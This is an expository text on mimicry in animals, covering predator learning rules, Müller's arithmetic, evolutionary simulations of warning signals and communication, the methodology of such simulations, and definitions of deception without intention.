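In Batesian mimicry, which Henry Walter Bates described in 1862, a harmless species (the mimic) copies the warning signal of a harmful one (the model). The hoverfly *Chrysotoxum festivum* has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp but no sting. A bird can usually find out that it is harmless only by attacking it, and a bird that leaves it alone misses a safe meal. In Müllerian mimicry, two or more harmful species share a warning signal, as many *Heliconius* butterflies do. Mimicry can also involve sound. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) gives the example of harmless moths that deter bats by imitating the sounds of toxic moths.

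Few of the mechanisms that keep other signals honest work when a hoverfly mimics a wasp. The wasp, the hoverfly and the bird are not related, and the bird doesn't recognise individual insects. But a bird that checks the signal by attacking a hoverfly gets to eat it, just as a bird that challenges a bluffer beside food can get the food.

### How a predator comes to avoid a pattern

Some predators avoid a pattern because their ancestors did better by avoiding it, and others learn. Franks (2005), in *Modelling the Evolution of Warning Signals and Mimicry with Individual-Based Simulations*, adapted a learning rule that John Turner and colleagues had used in 1984. Each predator has a rating between 0 and 1 for every colour pattern, and the higher the rating, the more likely it is to attack. After a meal, the rating for that pattern becomes

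old rating + α × (λ − old rating)

where λ is how good the prey was to eat, from 0 to 1. The learning rate α is 0.5 plus the distance between λ and 0.5, so very good and very bad meals teach more than mediocre ones.

If a young bird starts undecided, at 0.5, and eats a wasp with a λ of 0.1, its rating for yellow and black stripes falls to 0.14. If the next striped insect it eats is a hoverfly with a λ of 0.9, the rating rises to 0.82. Franks's predators also adjust their ratings of similar patterns, by a smaller amount, and they forget, so their ratings drift back towards 0.5 by 2% with each prey they meet.

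A harmful mimic helps protect the wasp it resembles, because birds that attack either one learn to avoid both. Fritz Müller worked out the benefit in 1879. Suppose birds have to kill 100 butterflies of each pattern every summer before they learn to avoid it, and that one harmful species has 1,000 butterflies and another has 9,000. If their patterns differ, each species loses 100. If they look alike, they lose 100 between them, about 10 from the rare species and 90 from the common one. The resemblance saves 9% of the rare species and about 0.1% of the common one. Relative to population size, the rare species gains 81 times as much, which is the square of the ratio between their numbers. Selection for resemblance is therefore much stronger on the rare species.

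### Why rare mimics do best

By the same rule as for alarm calls, a predator should avoid a pattern as long as attacking its bearers loses more on average than it gains. If a harmless mimic is worth 1, an attack on the model species costs 4, and a share m of the pattern's bearers are mimics, the average gain from attacking is

m − 4 × (1 − m) = 5m − 4

This is positive only when m is above 80%.

As with alarm calls, the response fades gradually if the stakes differ between birds, and a meal is worth more to a hungry bird. The table gives the average gain from an attack for birds in three conditions, assuming a bird always loses 4 when it attacks the model species.

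| Mimics' share of the pattern's bearers | Well-fed bird (a mimic is worth 1) | Hungry bird (worth 4) | Starving bird (worth 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | −3.2 | −2.0 |
| 30% | −2.5 | −1.6 | +2.0 |
| 60% | −1.0 | +0.8 | +8.0 |
| 90% | +0.5 | +3.2 | +14.0 |

As mimics become more common, more birds benefit from attacking, so each mimic is safest when mimics are rare, an effect called negative frequency dependence. Learning strengthens this effect, because birds get more good meals from animals with the pattern where mimics are common. Mimicry stops spreading once a mimic is no safer than an animal without the pattern. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* points out that this can happen before every member of a species is a mimic, so the species keeps both mimics and non-mimics.

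Harmless mimics can increase predation on the species they resemble. In *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, lizards that had learned to avoid a harmful *Crematogaster* ant often began eating it again after eating its harmless mimic from a nearby bowl. The lizards ate more of the harmful ants when mimics were close by. The researchers had the impression that a good meal made the lizards hasty.

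Several studies have found Batesian mimics living outside the range of their model species, where every animal with the pattern is a mimic and predators should eat them. *Eco-evolutionary metapopulation dynamics of Batesian mimicry* (2025) models the conditions for this in a metapopulation, a set of local populations linked by migration. Mimics should have difficulty surviving outside that range, because predators that rarely meet the harmful species forget their aversion to the pattern.

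### From cue to signal

Most mimicry theory starts with predators that already avoid a pattern. *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) started without such predators. It used Avida, software in which each organism is a small program that copies itself with mutations.

Prey moved around a 251-by-251 grid, ate what grew there, and needed 10 units of food to reproduce. Mutation could add an instruction to attack. An organism that killed another became a predator and gained a quarter of the food its victim had collected. The program made half of all newborn prey poisonous, a quarter safe and a quarter potential mimics, with up to 1,000 of each alive at a time. Each class looked different, but mutation could give potential mimics an instruction that changed their appearance.

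Eating a poisonous animal destroyed part of a predator's stored food, from 1% to all of it depending on the run. At a poison level of 10%, a predator with 9 units would drop to 8.1 and then have to eat eight young prey, each with 1 unit of food, before it could reproduce. Predators inherited either a general attack or one that worked only on prey with a particular appearance, and they didn't learn. Lehmann and colleagues ran 30 populations at each poison level for about 4,200 generations.

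Avoiding poisonous prey would have helped predators even at poison levels below 20%, but they seldom evolved to do so, probably because selection was too weak. Above 20% they nearly always did, and from 40% they did in every population. Potential mimics evolved to change their appearance at every poison level, but they clearly favoured the poisonous look only where predators had evolved to avoid it. There, they survived better than safe prey. Some kept other appearances, as expected if the disguise works less well when more prey use it.

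Mimics made it harder for avoidance to evolve, because predators needed stronger poison before they began to discriminate, but they didn't eliminate it. Avoidance persisted partly because the simulation limited the number of mimics. Twice as many poisonous prey were born as potential mimics, so mimics could be no more than a third of the newborn prey that ended up looking poisonous. Their share among survivors could be higher, but mimic species in nature have no such limit on their births.

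In Avida, the program assigned poisonous prey their appearance, so that appearance was only a cue. The first signal to evolve was the mimics' false appearance.

de Solan and Aubier (2019), in *The Evolutionary Importance of Cues in Protective Mimicry*, describe similar cases in nature, which they call cue mimicry. The spider *Myrmaplata plataleoides* has the body shape of a weaver ant. Predators avoid ants because they bite and spray acid, but the ant's shape evolved mainly for other reasons. Eyespots on insects may work in the same way, since they resemble the eyes of predators that hunt small birds. In *Eyespots in Automeris Moths Mimic Sympatric Owl Species*, artificial neural networks trained to tell moths' eyespots from owls' eyes kept confusing them, and more complex networks did no better. This is only indirect evidence about what birds see.

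*How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* describes two routes to mimicry from a state in which appearance carries no information. A harmful species and its predators may first establish a warning signal, which harmless prey then copy, or harmless prey may be the first to develop a feature that predators avoid. The Avida mimics resemble the second case, except that the predators' responses evolved over generations and were based entirely on a cue rather than a signal.

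### The chase

Once mimics are common, the model species does better if predators can tell it apart. Franks explains this with a version of the response rule that Oaten and colleagues published in 1975. It allows for mimics that don't match perfectly. A predator should attack an animal with appearance s if

b × f₁(s) × p > c × f₂(s) × q

where b is the value of a mimic, c is the cost of attacking the model species, and p and q are their shares of the prey. The terms f₁(s) and f₂(s) are how often mimics and the model species have that appearance.

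Suppose 85% of the striped insects in a meadow are hoverflies and 15% are wasps, and a bird gains b = 1 from eating a hoverfly and loses c = 4 from attacking a wasp. Attacking striped insects then benefits the bird on average. But if wasps have broad stripes twice as often as hoverflies, only 74% of the insects with broad stripes are hoverflies, and a bird that notices the difference should leave those insects alone. Wasps with broad stripes then survive better than other wasps, so wasps' stripes become broader. Broad stripes also help hoverflies survive, so their stripes become broader too.

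The mimic usually keeps up with changes in its model's appearance because it has more to lose. A hoverfly that no longer resembles a wasp is easy prey, whereas a wasp that hoverflies still resemble can sting. Franks and Noble (2004) found the same asymmetry when they let prey colours evolve in *Batesian mimics influence mimicry ring evolution*.

In a first, simple version of the simulation, each species had 100 animals, whose colours were numbers from 1 to 20 arranged in a circle. In every generation, a predator that learned from its meals chose 30 times between two randomly drawn animals, and the survivors reproduced. After 5,000 generations, a harmless species had come to match a harmful one, or nearly so, however different their colours had been at the start. This happened partly because predators preferred harmless prey in familiar colours. Harmless animals with unusual colours survived,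 so the species kept changing colour until it reached the one that predators avoided. The predator also had to eat one animal from each pair, so a mimic needed only to look less appealing than the alternative.

Ants in Europe may be at different stages of such a chase. *Evolutionary arms race in ant-ant mimicry* (Kraker and Wagner, 2025) reports that *Camponotus lateralis*, the mimic in the lizard experiment, lags behind its regional model species in colour and size. *A Lizard Predation Experiment* suggests that *Crematogaster* ants may have evolved varied colours to avoid confusion with their mimics. The lag fits this idea, but it would also appear if the mimic were slow to adapt to each region and the model species had never evolved away from it.

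### Bright colours as an escape

Batesian mimicry evolved so readily in these simulations that Turner asked why it isn't more common in nature. One possible answer is that colours in the simulations affected only what predators recognised, whereas in nature bright colours also make an insect easier to find.

That makes warning colours themselves hard to explain. The usual account is that predators learn to avoid bright prey faster and remember them longer, but predators may have evolved these habits because bright prey were already harmful. Franks also re-ran a 2002 model by Thomas Sherratt in which predators evolve. The predators evolved to attack camouflaged prey more readily than conspicuous prey. But when Franks let the prey's conspicuousness evolve too, the prey always became camouflaged, because predators found bright prey more often and their reluctance to attack them didn't make up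 for this. The prey ended up slightly less camouflaged than another population that predators attacked more, so they benefited a little from looking different.

In *Do unprofitable prey evolve traits that profitable prey find difficult to exploit?*, Sherratt and Franks (2005) asked whether harmful prey might evolve bright colours to escape their mimics. In their equations, set out in Franks's thesis, a harmful and a harmless species can each be camouflaged or conspicuous. Predators can always tell camouflaged prey from conspicuous prey, but they confuse the two species to some degree when both have the same form.

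In one case, predators detected conspicuous prey four times as often as camouflaged prey. When predators could tell the harmful and harmless species apart more easily in the conspicuous form, the harmful species became conspicuous and the harmless one stayed camouflaged. When predators could tell them apart more easily in the camouflaged form, both species became camouflaged. Both also became camouflaged when predators could not tell them apart in either form and gained more from eating harmless prey than they lost from eating harmful prey.

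Invented numbers show why brightness can suit only the harmful species. Suppose predators find 80% of bright animals and 20% of camouflaged ones:

| | Attacked if found | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, bright | 5% | 4% |
| Harmful, camouflaged | 40% | 8% |
| Harmless, bright | 95% | 76% |
| Harmless, camouflaged | 60% | 12% |

Bright warning patterns involve the kind of signalling trade-off that Számadó and colleagues describe. Being found is a small risk for an animal that predators recognise as harmful, but a serious one for an animal they recognise as food. If harmless animals could match the bright pattern perfectly, they would run the same risk as the harmful ones, and the trade-off would disappear.

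Sherratt and Franks fixed how easily predators confused the species, so mimics couldn't improve. In *Warning Signals Evolve to Disengage Batesian Mimics*, Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt (2009) let both harmful prey and their mimics evolve. Harmful prey often evolved to look different from their mimics while staying camouflaged, especially when their appearance could vary in several respects. Bright warning signals evolved readily when there were more ways to stand out from the background than to match it. On bark, for example, only a few shades of brown may hide a moth, while red, yellow, white and blue all make it stand out. Bright colours therefore give a harmful species more ways to look different from its mimics.

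The more harmful a species was, the brighter it became. In *Researchers break the animal kingdom's colour code* (2009), Franks says that nastier animals can more safely look distinctive, and compares them to companies that guard their brands. A very poisonous frog loses little when a bird sees and recognises it.

### What slows or ends the chase

A wasp with a completely new pattern would have no mimics, but predators would not have learned to avoid it. Under Franks's learning rule, a bird that rates ordinary wasps at 0.14 might start at 0.5 for the new pattern. The model species therefore has to change in steps small enough for predators to apply what they have learned, and mimics can often match small steps.

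A model species is sometimes under little selective pressure to change its pattern. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* describes a simulation in which mimics can do much less harm to the model species when there is enough other prey. Predators with plenty to eat don't need to find out whether a striped insect is harmful. The mimic still benefits, and the model species loses little by sharing its pattern.

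Mimics can also stop improving before they match perfectly. Suppose again, in the formula from Oaten and colleagues, that a predator gains 1 by attacking a mimic and loses 4 by attacking a member of the model species. If the two are equally common, the predator should attack only animals whose appearance is more than four times as common among mimics as in the model species. A hoverfly whose appearance is three times as common among hoverflies as among wasps is therefore as safe as a perfect copy. If wasps outnumber hoverflies by ten to one, the ratio has to exceed 40 before the predator gains by attacking.

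In *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, Sherratt (2002) used a signal detection model, which calculates the best response to uncertain evidence. He found that beyond a certain resemblance, there is little or no further selection for accuracy if the mimicked species is harmful to attack or if mimics are rare or not very profitable to catch. The threshold is less sharp for real predators, which differ in hunger and eyesight. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, note that predators eat inaccurate mimics more often than accurate ones.

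Lehmann and colleagues tested poor mimicry in Avida by letting predators see a mimic's disguise only 10% of the time and its true appearance otherwise. They conclude that strong poison favours mimicry even when it is this imperfect, but their results only weakly support this. The share of potential mimics that posed as poisonous was 0.58 and 0.73 times the share with perfect disguises at poison levels of 10% and 20%, but only 0.29 to 0.41 times at the four higher levels. Since the share with perfect disguises can't exceed 100%, at most 41% of potential mimics posed as poisonous with a poor disguise at those higher levels. A third would have done so without any selection if mutation had produced the three appearances equally often.

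*Predator decision-making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems* (2025) suggests that imperfect mimicry may also steady the numbers of predators and prey. In its model, predators judge a mimic's resemblance to the species it copies partly by how common each kind of prey is. Predators then attack poor mimics less often. Intermediate resemblance stabilised the community and increased the number of mimics. These results concern population sizes, so they don't show that the animals' colours would stop evolving.

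The chase can also end because a simulation artificially limits appearance. In a 1999 simulation by Holmgren and Enquist, which used neural networks as predators, mimics sometimes trapped the model species at the edge of the range of possible appearances. Franks doubts that real animals face such edges, so he arranges his colours in a circle.

### How mimics change mimicry rings

Biologists call a group of harmful species that share a pattern a mimicry ring. Several rings often exist in the same place, although Müller's arithmetic seems to favour a single one. An assassin bug in Japan even looks like a rove beetle as a nymph and a bombardier beetle as an adult, according to *Mimicry between adult rove beetles and assassin bug nymphs with unequal defenses*.

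In Franks and Noble's simple simulation, two harmful species evolved a shared colour only if they started within about four steps of each other on a circle of 20 colours. Beyond that distance, predators didn't connect the two colours, so neither protected an animal with a colour in between. When a harmless species was added, the two harmful ones converged wherever they had started. The harmless species mimicked one of them, driving its colour round the circle until it was close to the other's.

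Franks and Noble then simulated larger communities. Each prey animal had two colour genes, with values from 1 to 200, and each species had 300 members. A population of predators learned and generalised, and in each generation a naive predator replaced the oldest one. Every newborn prey animal differed from its parent, usually only slightly. Franks and Noble ran each community 20 times, for 200,000 generations each time.

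With only harmful species, several mimicry rings formed and barely changed over the last 50,000 generations. Predators generalised only between similar colours, so species could affect each other's protection only if their colours were within about 15 units. A circle of that radius covers less than 2% of the possible colours, so rings seldom meet by chance. Adding harmless species reduced the number of rings, because mimics kept the rings' colours changing until some rings met and merged. The number of rings stopped falling beyond about four harmless species. In the simple simulation, a large excess of mimics almost always prevented harmful species from sharing a colour, because predators don't avoid a pattern when too many of the prey that have it are harmless.

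Franks predicts from this that large rings should have proportionally more harmless mimics than small ones. That pattern alone wouldn't confirm the mechanism, though, because a large ring can also protect more mimics that arrive after it has formed.

Rings may stay separate for other reasons too. In *The Limits of Evolutionary Convergence in Sympatry*, Maisonneuve, Elias and colleagues (2023) attribute local diversity partly to reproductive interference, in which animals waste effort courting members of similar-looking species, and partly to the species' histories. De Solan and Aubier suggest that differences in cues such as body size could keep predators from treating two species as one even when their colours match, but say this needs testing.

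### When the species are not equally harmful

Biologists usually call Müllerian mimicry honest because every species with the pattern is harmful, and predators gain by avoiding them all. In nature, though, species that share a pattern are rarely equally harmful.

Predators have to learn which patterns to avoid, so when two unpalatable species share a pattern, the milder one's effect on the other depends on whether a mildly unpleasant meal strengthens or weakens the predators' aversion. Suppose a predator loses 4 by attacking one species and 1 by attacking the other. If it already knew this, it should avoid the shared pattern whatever the mixture, because every attack is a loss, and the milder species would seem to do the other no harm.

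If the harm from each meal adds up, both species benefit from looking alike. Suppose a bird stops attacking a pattern after its meals have done it 12 units of harm in total. If one species does 4 units of harm per meal and the other does 1, the bird kills 3 of the first species or 12 of the second when it meets either alone. If the two are equally common and look alike, the average meal does 2.5 units of harm and the bird stops after about 4.8 kills, or 2.4 from each species.

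Under Franks's learning rule, however, eating a mildly harmful animal can weaken an aversion. If a bird's rating has fallen to 0.14 after a very bad meal, eating a milder animal with a λ of 0.4 raises it to 0.30, and the bird becomes more likely to attack the more harmful species too. Michael Speed found this effect in a 1993 computer model and called it quasi-Batesian mimicry, because a species with a real defence can be a parasite on a better defended one.

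MacDougall and Dawkins objected in 1999 that Speed's model left out predators' mistakes in telling species apart. When they added these mistakes, both harmful species gained from looking alike, because predators were less likely to mistake either of them for a third, edible species. Speed and Turner replied that this version left out forgetting, which the original had included, and that the original predicted mutual benefit between species that were nearly equally harmful, not only exactly so.

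Experiments with great tits have given mixed evidence on whether less defended mimics increase attacks on better-defended prey. In *Mimicry between unequally defended prey can be parasitic*, Ruxton, Mappes and colleagues used the birds as predators of artificial prey and found evidence of quasi-Batesian mimicry. *The golden mimicry complex uses a wide spectrum of defence* reports that tits attacked well-defended artificial prey more often when less defended mimics were common and food was restricted. It also cites a study in which wild-caught tits equally avoided four species of true bugs that had similar warning colours but different levels of defence.

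Hunger could explain part of the difference. Sherratt, Speed and Ruxton showed in a 2004 model that hungry predators with little other prey do better to eat mildly defended animals. If eating such an animal is worth 1 to a hungry bird and eating one of the more harmful species is still worth −4, the milder species is effectively a Batesian mimic. The bird then gains on average from attacking animals with the shared pattern once more than 80% of them belong to the milder species. The same two species are Müllerian mimics to a well-fed bird.

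By the usual definition, the shared pattern is an honest signal to both birds as long as the milder species stays below 80%, because both birds gain on average by avoiding the pattern. But the hungry bird also misses meals worth eating, which benefits the milder species.

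## What evolutionary simulations can establish

Franks programmed his simulated birds to forget 2% of what they have learned with every prey animal they meet. Every simulation of signalling rests on many choices like this one, and how much they matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### Four kinds of claim

Evolutionary simulations can most easily show that something is possible. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, did this in 1837 with what Bullock (1997), in *Evolutionary Simulation Models*, considers the first evolutionary simulation model. Some geologists saw sudden breaks in the rocks as evidence of miracles. Babbage replied that a calculating machine following one unchanging program could print the whole numbers up to, say, 100,000 and then jump to 200,000, so a break doesn't require outside interference. His argument didn't depend on how rocks form,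 so it couldn't show that any particular break had an ordinary cause.

A single simulated outcome can also refute a general argument, if the program contains the argument's premises. Early students of animal behaviour thought that selection would make threats ever clearer, because a species whose members signal accurately does better. *From monkey alarm calls to human language* (Noble, de Ruiter and Arnold) cites this as reasoning that sounded right until biologists modelled it formally. When two males compete for one female, mutants that lie or hide their intentions can invade a population of truth-tellers.

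More often, an argument just lacks a premise. In Noble's simulations, selfish signals became costly, as Krebs and Dawkins had predicted, but only when something kept listeners responding, such as a side benefit of having sensitive ears.

It is harder to establish whether a population would reach an outcome, because that depends on the starting point, the mutations and the time available. When Blythe and Scott-Phillips started with agents that neither moved nor used their lights, communication never emerged in 500 runs. That result would be unlikely if the chance of communication emerging were above about 0.6% per run. But each mutation changed only one of an agent's four numbers, and several have to change before lights lead anyone to food, so communication might emerge with larger mutations or more generations.

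The hardest claim to establish is that a mechanism explains the behaviour of a real species. Kinship, repeated meetings and signal cost can all keep alarm calls honest in a model, so a working model of one doesn't rule out the others. A biologist also needs measurements showing that the species meets the model's conditions, and an observation that would differ under a rival mechanism. The best evidence comes from changing the supposed cause, as Popat and colleagues did with relatedness in bacteria.

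Noble concluded in 1998 that his models predicted reliable communication in surprisingly few circumstances, and that a serious gap remained between these predictions and the data on animals. The gap suggests that the models left out something that keeps real signals reliable, or that biologists had misjudged which animals have conflicting interests.

### Thought experiments that nobody can see through

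In an ordinary thought experiment, a reader can follow each step. If every monkey in a troop flees from every alarm, a monkey can get fruit for itself by giving a false one. In a simulation, the conclusion also follows from the premises, because the computer only applies them, but it may be very hard to see why. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000), in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, argue that researchers therefore have to investigate the simulation itself, much as they would investigate an animal. They contrast this with treating simulations as realistic copies of nature. Noble, for example, tested whether the opening moves in his contest simulation were signals of strength by stopping the simulated animals from seeing each other.

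Access to a simulation's source code isn't enough to explain its results. MacLennan and Burghardt noticed that some of their organisms' symbols stood for several states, and wondered whether groups within the population had their own dialects. They wrote that there need be no mystery, because the process was "completely transparent", but they didn't settle the question. *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication* (Noble and Cliff, 1996) settled it by comparing the organisms' genes. After 20,000 breeding cycles these were about 99.5% identical, so the whole population was using one inefficient signalling code.

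Philosophers have debated this opacity too. Beisbart (2021) traces their interest to Paul Humphreys, who argued that the link between a simulation's inputs and outputs is opaque, roughly because nobody can know all the computational steps. That is less of a problem for a small signalling program, which could print every birth and death, but such a list would not explain why a population became honest.

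Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (*The computational philosophy*, 2021) argue that philosophers should use simulations for many of the same reasons as thought experiments, and that simulations serve some goals better. El Skaf and Stuart (*Scientific Models and Thought Experiments*, 2025) report the more cautious view that the two can sometimes do the same job without being equivalent sources of knowledge. Buzzoni (*Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments*, 2025) also sees a subtle but important difference between them. In practice, a reader can check a thought experiment about signalling by thinking it through, but often has to rebuild a signalling simulation to check it.

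*Empiricism in Artificial Life* (Silverman and Bullock, 2004) describes the hope that artificial life will supply new empirical data, which could let researchers distinguish the basic properties of living things from accidents of evolution on Earth. Noble rejects the idea that simulations are alternative worlds worth studying for their own sake. His view seems right for signalling, since researchers learn something new about their assumptions from a surprising result, and the result applies to animals only as far as those assumptions do.

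### Checking the program against a game

Harris and Bullock recommend building simulations on games that theorists have already solved. The assumptions of a game-theoretic model are clear, but its equations soon become unmanageable as modellers add detail. Simulations can handle the detail, but outsiders find them hard to assess.

Harris and Bullock tried this with Hurd's game, where honesty depends on what signalling costs high-quality and low-quality senders. A sender had two possible acts, such as singing and staying quiet, and each act had its own cost for each kind of sender. They used nine levels for each of the four costs, which gave 6,561 combinations, and ran 20 populations for each combination.

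The mathematics provided a check on the program. Honesty evolved where Hurd's condition predicted it. The condition also implies that only the difference between the costs of the two acts matters, and raising or lowering both costs together had no effect. An error in how the program handled costs would probably have shown up in these results.

The simulation also showed two effects that the condition leaves out. Honesty declined gradually past the predicted boundary instead of stopping there, and receivers often believed signals even when nearly all senders behaved alike. If all senders behaved alike, signals would carry no information and every receiver strategy would do equally well. But with 100 senders and a 3% mutation rate, a few usually behave differently. When signalling lowers the fitness of low-quality senders more than that of high-quality senders, the few informative senders are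 mostly honest, which gives receivers who believe signals a small advantage.

Harris and Bullock counted a strategy as favoured if more than 37 of the 100 senders or receivers used it at the end, since random behaviour should give about 25. But offspring copy their parents, so a strategy can become that common by chance. Chance alone can't explain the results, because believers predominated where signalling was more costly for low-quality senders, and disbelievers where it was more costly for high-quality ones.

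### What held up when others rebuilt a simulation

Noble and Cliff each wrote their own version of MacLennan and Burghardt's program from the published descriptions. MacLennan and Burghardt had reported results for one starting population, which they said was typical. Noble and Cliff ran 20 populations under each condition, and later repeated this with a different rule for taking turns. The table shows how much the average score rose per 10,000 breeding cycles.

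| Condition | MacLennan and Burghardt | Replication, fixed turns | Replication, random turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication blocked | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Communication allowed | 9.7 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| Communication and learning | 37.1 | 10.6 | 33.7 |

The main result held, since communication evolved again and raised scores.

The finding that learning helped did not hold under the original rule, in which organisms took turns in a fixed order. The difference between 10.6 and 14.6 is small compared with the variation between runs, so the result is better evidence that learning doesn't reliably help than that it hurts. But the codes were clearly less orderly with learning than without it.

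When the organisms took turns in random order, learning helped again. In a fixed order, an organism keeps hearing the same neighbour, and private states last for five rounds. An organism that guesses wrong and corrects its table can therefore score up to four more points with the same answer. Scores started above 40 with learning, compared with about 6 from guessing. This probably weakened selection, because an organism could do well whatever table it had inherited.

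Random turn order almost reproduces MacLennan and Burghardt's figure for learning, but it doesn't explain their scores. Their population ended with an average score of 60, compared with 46 under fixed turns and 22 under random turns. Noble and Cliff could not find the source of the discrepancy.

Noble and Cliff also found a strategy that lets organisms score highly without communicating. Every organism in state A writes x, and all the others bet that the last writer was in state A. Only x is ever written, so the public symbol carries no information, but the bet succeeds nearly every time. Seven organisms in eight score in each round, for an average of 87.5, whereas actual runs without learning ended at about 13. Noble and Cliff saw this strategy evolve fully only when there were no more than four states and four symbols. With eight states, populations improved faster the fewer symbols they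 had, and one symbol came to account for about 41% of use, which suggests that they were moving towards the same strategy.

Noble and Cliff concluded that the original experiment combined too many questions, including how symbols get meanings, when to write and when to act, and what learning adds. They proposed starting with agents that either communicate or stay mute, and then varying who benefits. Noble's later two-state game is close to this plan.

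### Who gets to be a parent

In *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*, Reggia, Schulz and colleagues varied the rules of evolution. Their agents looked for food and fled from predators on a 60 by 60 grid. One gene set whether an agent gave and heeded calls about food, and another did the same for predators. All agents started without signals, and the researchers ran each setting 15 times for 100,000 time steps.

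In the first simulation, which had no food or predators, half of the agents still ended up with each kind of signal because mutation switched the genes on as often as off. Selection therefore favours signalling only if more than half of agents end up with it.

To replace agents that died, the program drew a group of candidates and made the two best-fed ones parents. If it drew only two, both became parents, so only survival mattered. With groups of two, 20 predators on the grid and no food calls allowed, 95% of agents evolved to give and heed alarms. That fell to 22% with groups of three and 4% with groups of ten.

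Alarm callers spent 33% of their time fleeing in the first of these cases, compared with 14% for other agents. Predators killed fewer of them, but more of them starved, and overall they survived slightly better. Once parenthood depended on stored food, the lost meals mattered more than the extra survival. The claim that alarm calls evolve where there are many predators is therefore incomplete without an account of what limits breeding. Reggia and colleagues don't claim that either rule is right, and they note that real animals can reduce predation without interfering with feeding, for example by living in groups.

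Mating and birthplace mattered too. The table shows the share of agents that gave and heeded food calls when there were eight food sites with only ten units each.

| Candidates per pair of parents | Random mates, offspring placed anywhere | Nearby mates, offspring placed near parents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 89% |
| 10 | 24% | 66% |

Selection worked against food calls under random mating, because callers attracted competitors to a small meal, but the calls spread under local mating. Callers gathered at food sites, so a caller's nearest potential mate was often another caller. Placing offspring near their parents also surrounded callers with relatives. Reggia and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by placing offspring near agents that are not their parents.

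They compare their results with field reports, in which birds and mammals seldom give food calls and do so for rich food that is hard to find. The match is encouraging, but several of the examples involve benefits that the model leaves out. Ravens that call at a carcass attract others that help them against the resident pair, and female rhesus macaques avoid punishment by males when they call.

### Choices that modellers have to make

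A simulated population can't evolve a strategy that the program doesn't contain. In Reggia and colleagues' simulation, the same gene controls calling and listening, so no agent can listen without calling, and none can give a false call. They defend this design for species in which callers or their close relatives benefit, such as meerkats and many social insects, and accept that a silent listener should do better among unrelated competitors. Agents that called about food often lost it to the agents they attracted, so adding silent listeners might well have changed the results.

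Game theorists also choose a list of strategies in advance, and a short list makes results easier to understand. But it matters if the list leaves out a strategy the animal could use, such as a parent bird feeding a silent chick in the Sir Philip Sidney game.

A single run can show that an outcome is possible, so MacLennan and Burghardt's one population was enough for their main point. Claims about what usually happens need more runs. If an outcome occurs in a fifth of populations, three runs will all miss it about half the time, and 20 runs will all miss it about 1% of the time. Ackley and Littman's runs took weeks, which could justify doing only a few, but that is harder to justify with smaller programs. Noble and Cliff's program took about 80 seconds per run in 1996, and Reggia and colleagues did roughly 11,000 runs by using 45 workstations at a time.

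Mutation is harder to get right, because biologists rarely know how genes produce a behaviour. Grafen's "phenotypic gambit" is to ignore this problem and compare the strategies directly, which Noble and Cliff think usually works. But a simulation has to specify how one strategy mutates into another. For MacLennan and Burghardt's organisms to respond consistently to a symbol, eight entries in their tables must agree, one for each of the organism's own private states, even though that state is irrelevant to the response. Noble and Cliff suspected that organisms with a single rule for each symbol would evolve much faster, but had not tested this. Any mutation scheme is somewhat arbitrary, so a result is more trustworthy if it also holds under a different scheme.

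The choice of payoffs can also determine a simulation's result in advance. Noble and Cliff complain that researchers too often design a simulation to evolve something and then report it as a surprise. MacLennan and Burghardt openly rewarded successful communication, which is a problem only if someone takes their result as an explanation of why animals communicate. For that purpose, Noble, de Ruiter and Arnold want a model in which the behaviour may or may not evolve, depending on the conditions. Noble's simulations of 121 payoff combinations meet this standard, since communication lasted in some and collapsed in others.

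### Fewer explanations for a monkey's call

Male putty-nosed monkeys in the forests of eastern Nigeria have two main calls, "pyow" and "hack". Arnold and Zuberbühler played recordings of different sequences and found that a group's movements depended on the order of the calls. Pyows followed by hacks made a group travel.

The playbacks can't distinguish between several explanations. The sequence might describe a leopard or be an order to leave. The male might be calling by reflex, acting on an internal picture of his surroundings, or calling because he believes the others haven't seen the leopard.

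Noble and colleagues propose two ways to narrow down the explanations. One is to ask whether the behaviour could have evolved from a population without calls, in which monkeys at most react to the noise that others make. If no plausible conditions lead from there to the proposed system, the explanation should be rejected. The other is to build callers and listeners of increasing mental sophistication and find the simplest ones that produce the observed behaviour. Each extra ability would slightly reduce fitness, so that it evolves only if it is useful.

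They describe this as a plan and report no results for the monkeys, but an earlier model by Noble and others shows how it could work. Rats learn which foods are safe by smelling one another's breath. The simulated rats could evolve to ignore breath, to copy every rat, or to copy only healthy ones. Copying every rat was stable under realistic assumptions about how common poison is, perhaps because a rat that eats something deadly doesn't come back for others to smell. Biologists can therefore explain why rats copy their companions without assuming that they judge their companions' health.

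There is no evidence that calling monkeys take their audience into account, so a simple rule may be enough for them. Listeners seem to need more, because females who hear thunder or a falling tree before the hack calls look up briefly and then towards the source of the noise. A fixed response to each call can't produce this, so a listener must at least combine the call with its context.

Showing that a simple rule is enough doesn't prove that the monkeys use it. Noble and colleagues say such models only set a lower bound on the complexity needed. They also expect critics to object that a simulated forest favours simple minds if predators are the only thing to communicate about, and they plan to add food calls, courtship and fights to see when reasoning about others becomes useful. The model also needs field data on how often predators attack, how often they succeed, and how much hiding helps.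 If the simulated leopards attacked too rarely, an ability that saves lives in the real forest could seem to waste energy.

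## Defining deception without intention

A male putty-nosed monkey that sees a leopard may call by reflex, or because he believes the others haven't seen it. The same uncertainty applies to a capuchin that gives a false alarm near food. Whether its call counts as deception depends on whether the definition includes an intention to deceive.

### What the traditional definition leaves out

Philosophers have traditionally held that one person deceives another by intentionally causing a false belief. A harmless butterfly with the warning colours of a poisonous one doesn't meet this condition, because it didn't choose its colours and almost certainly has no understanding of what birds believe. The bird may not have a false belief either, if it simply inherited a reluctance to attack that pattern. Yet biologists treat such butterflies as a standard case of deception.

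Fallis and Lewis (2019) argue in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that the definition is too narrow even for people. A big bet at poker may not convince anyone that the player has a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make an opponent fold.

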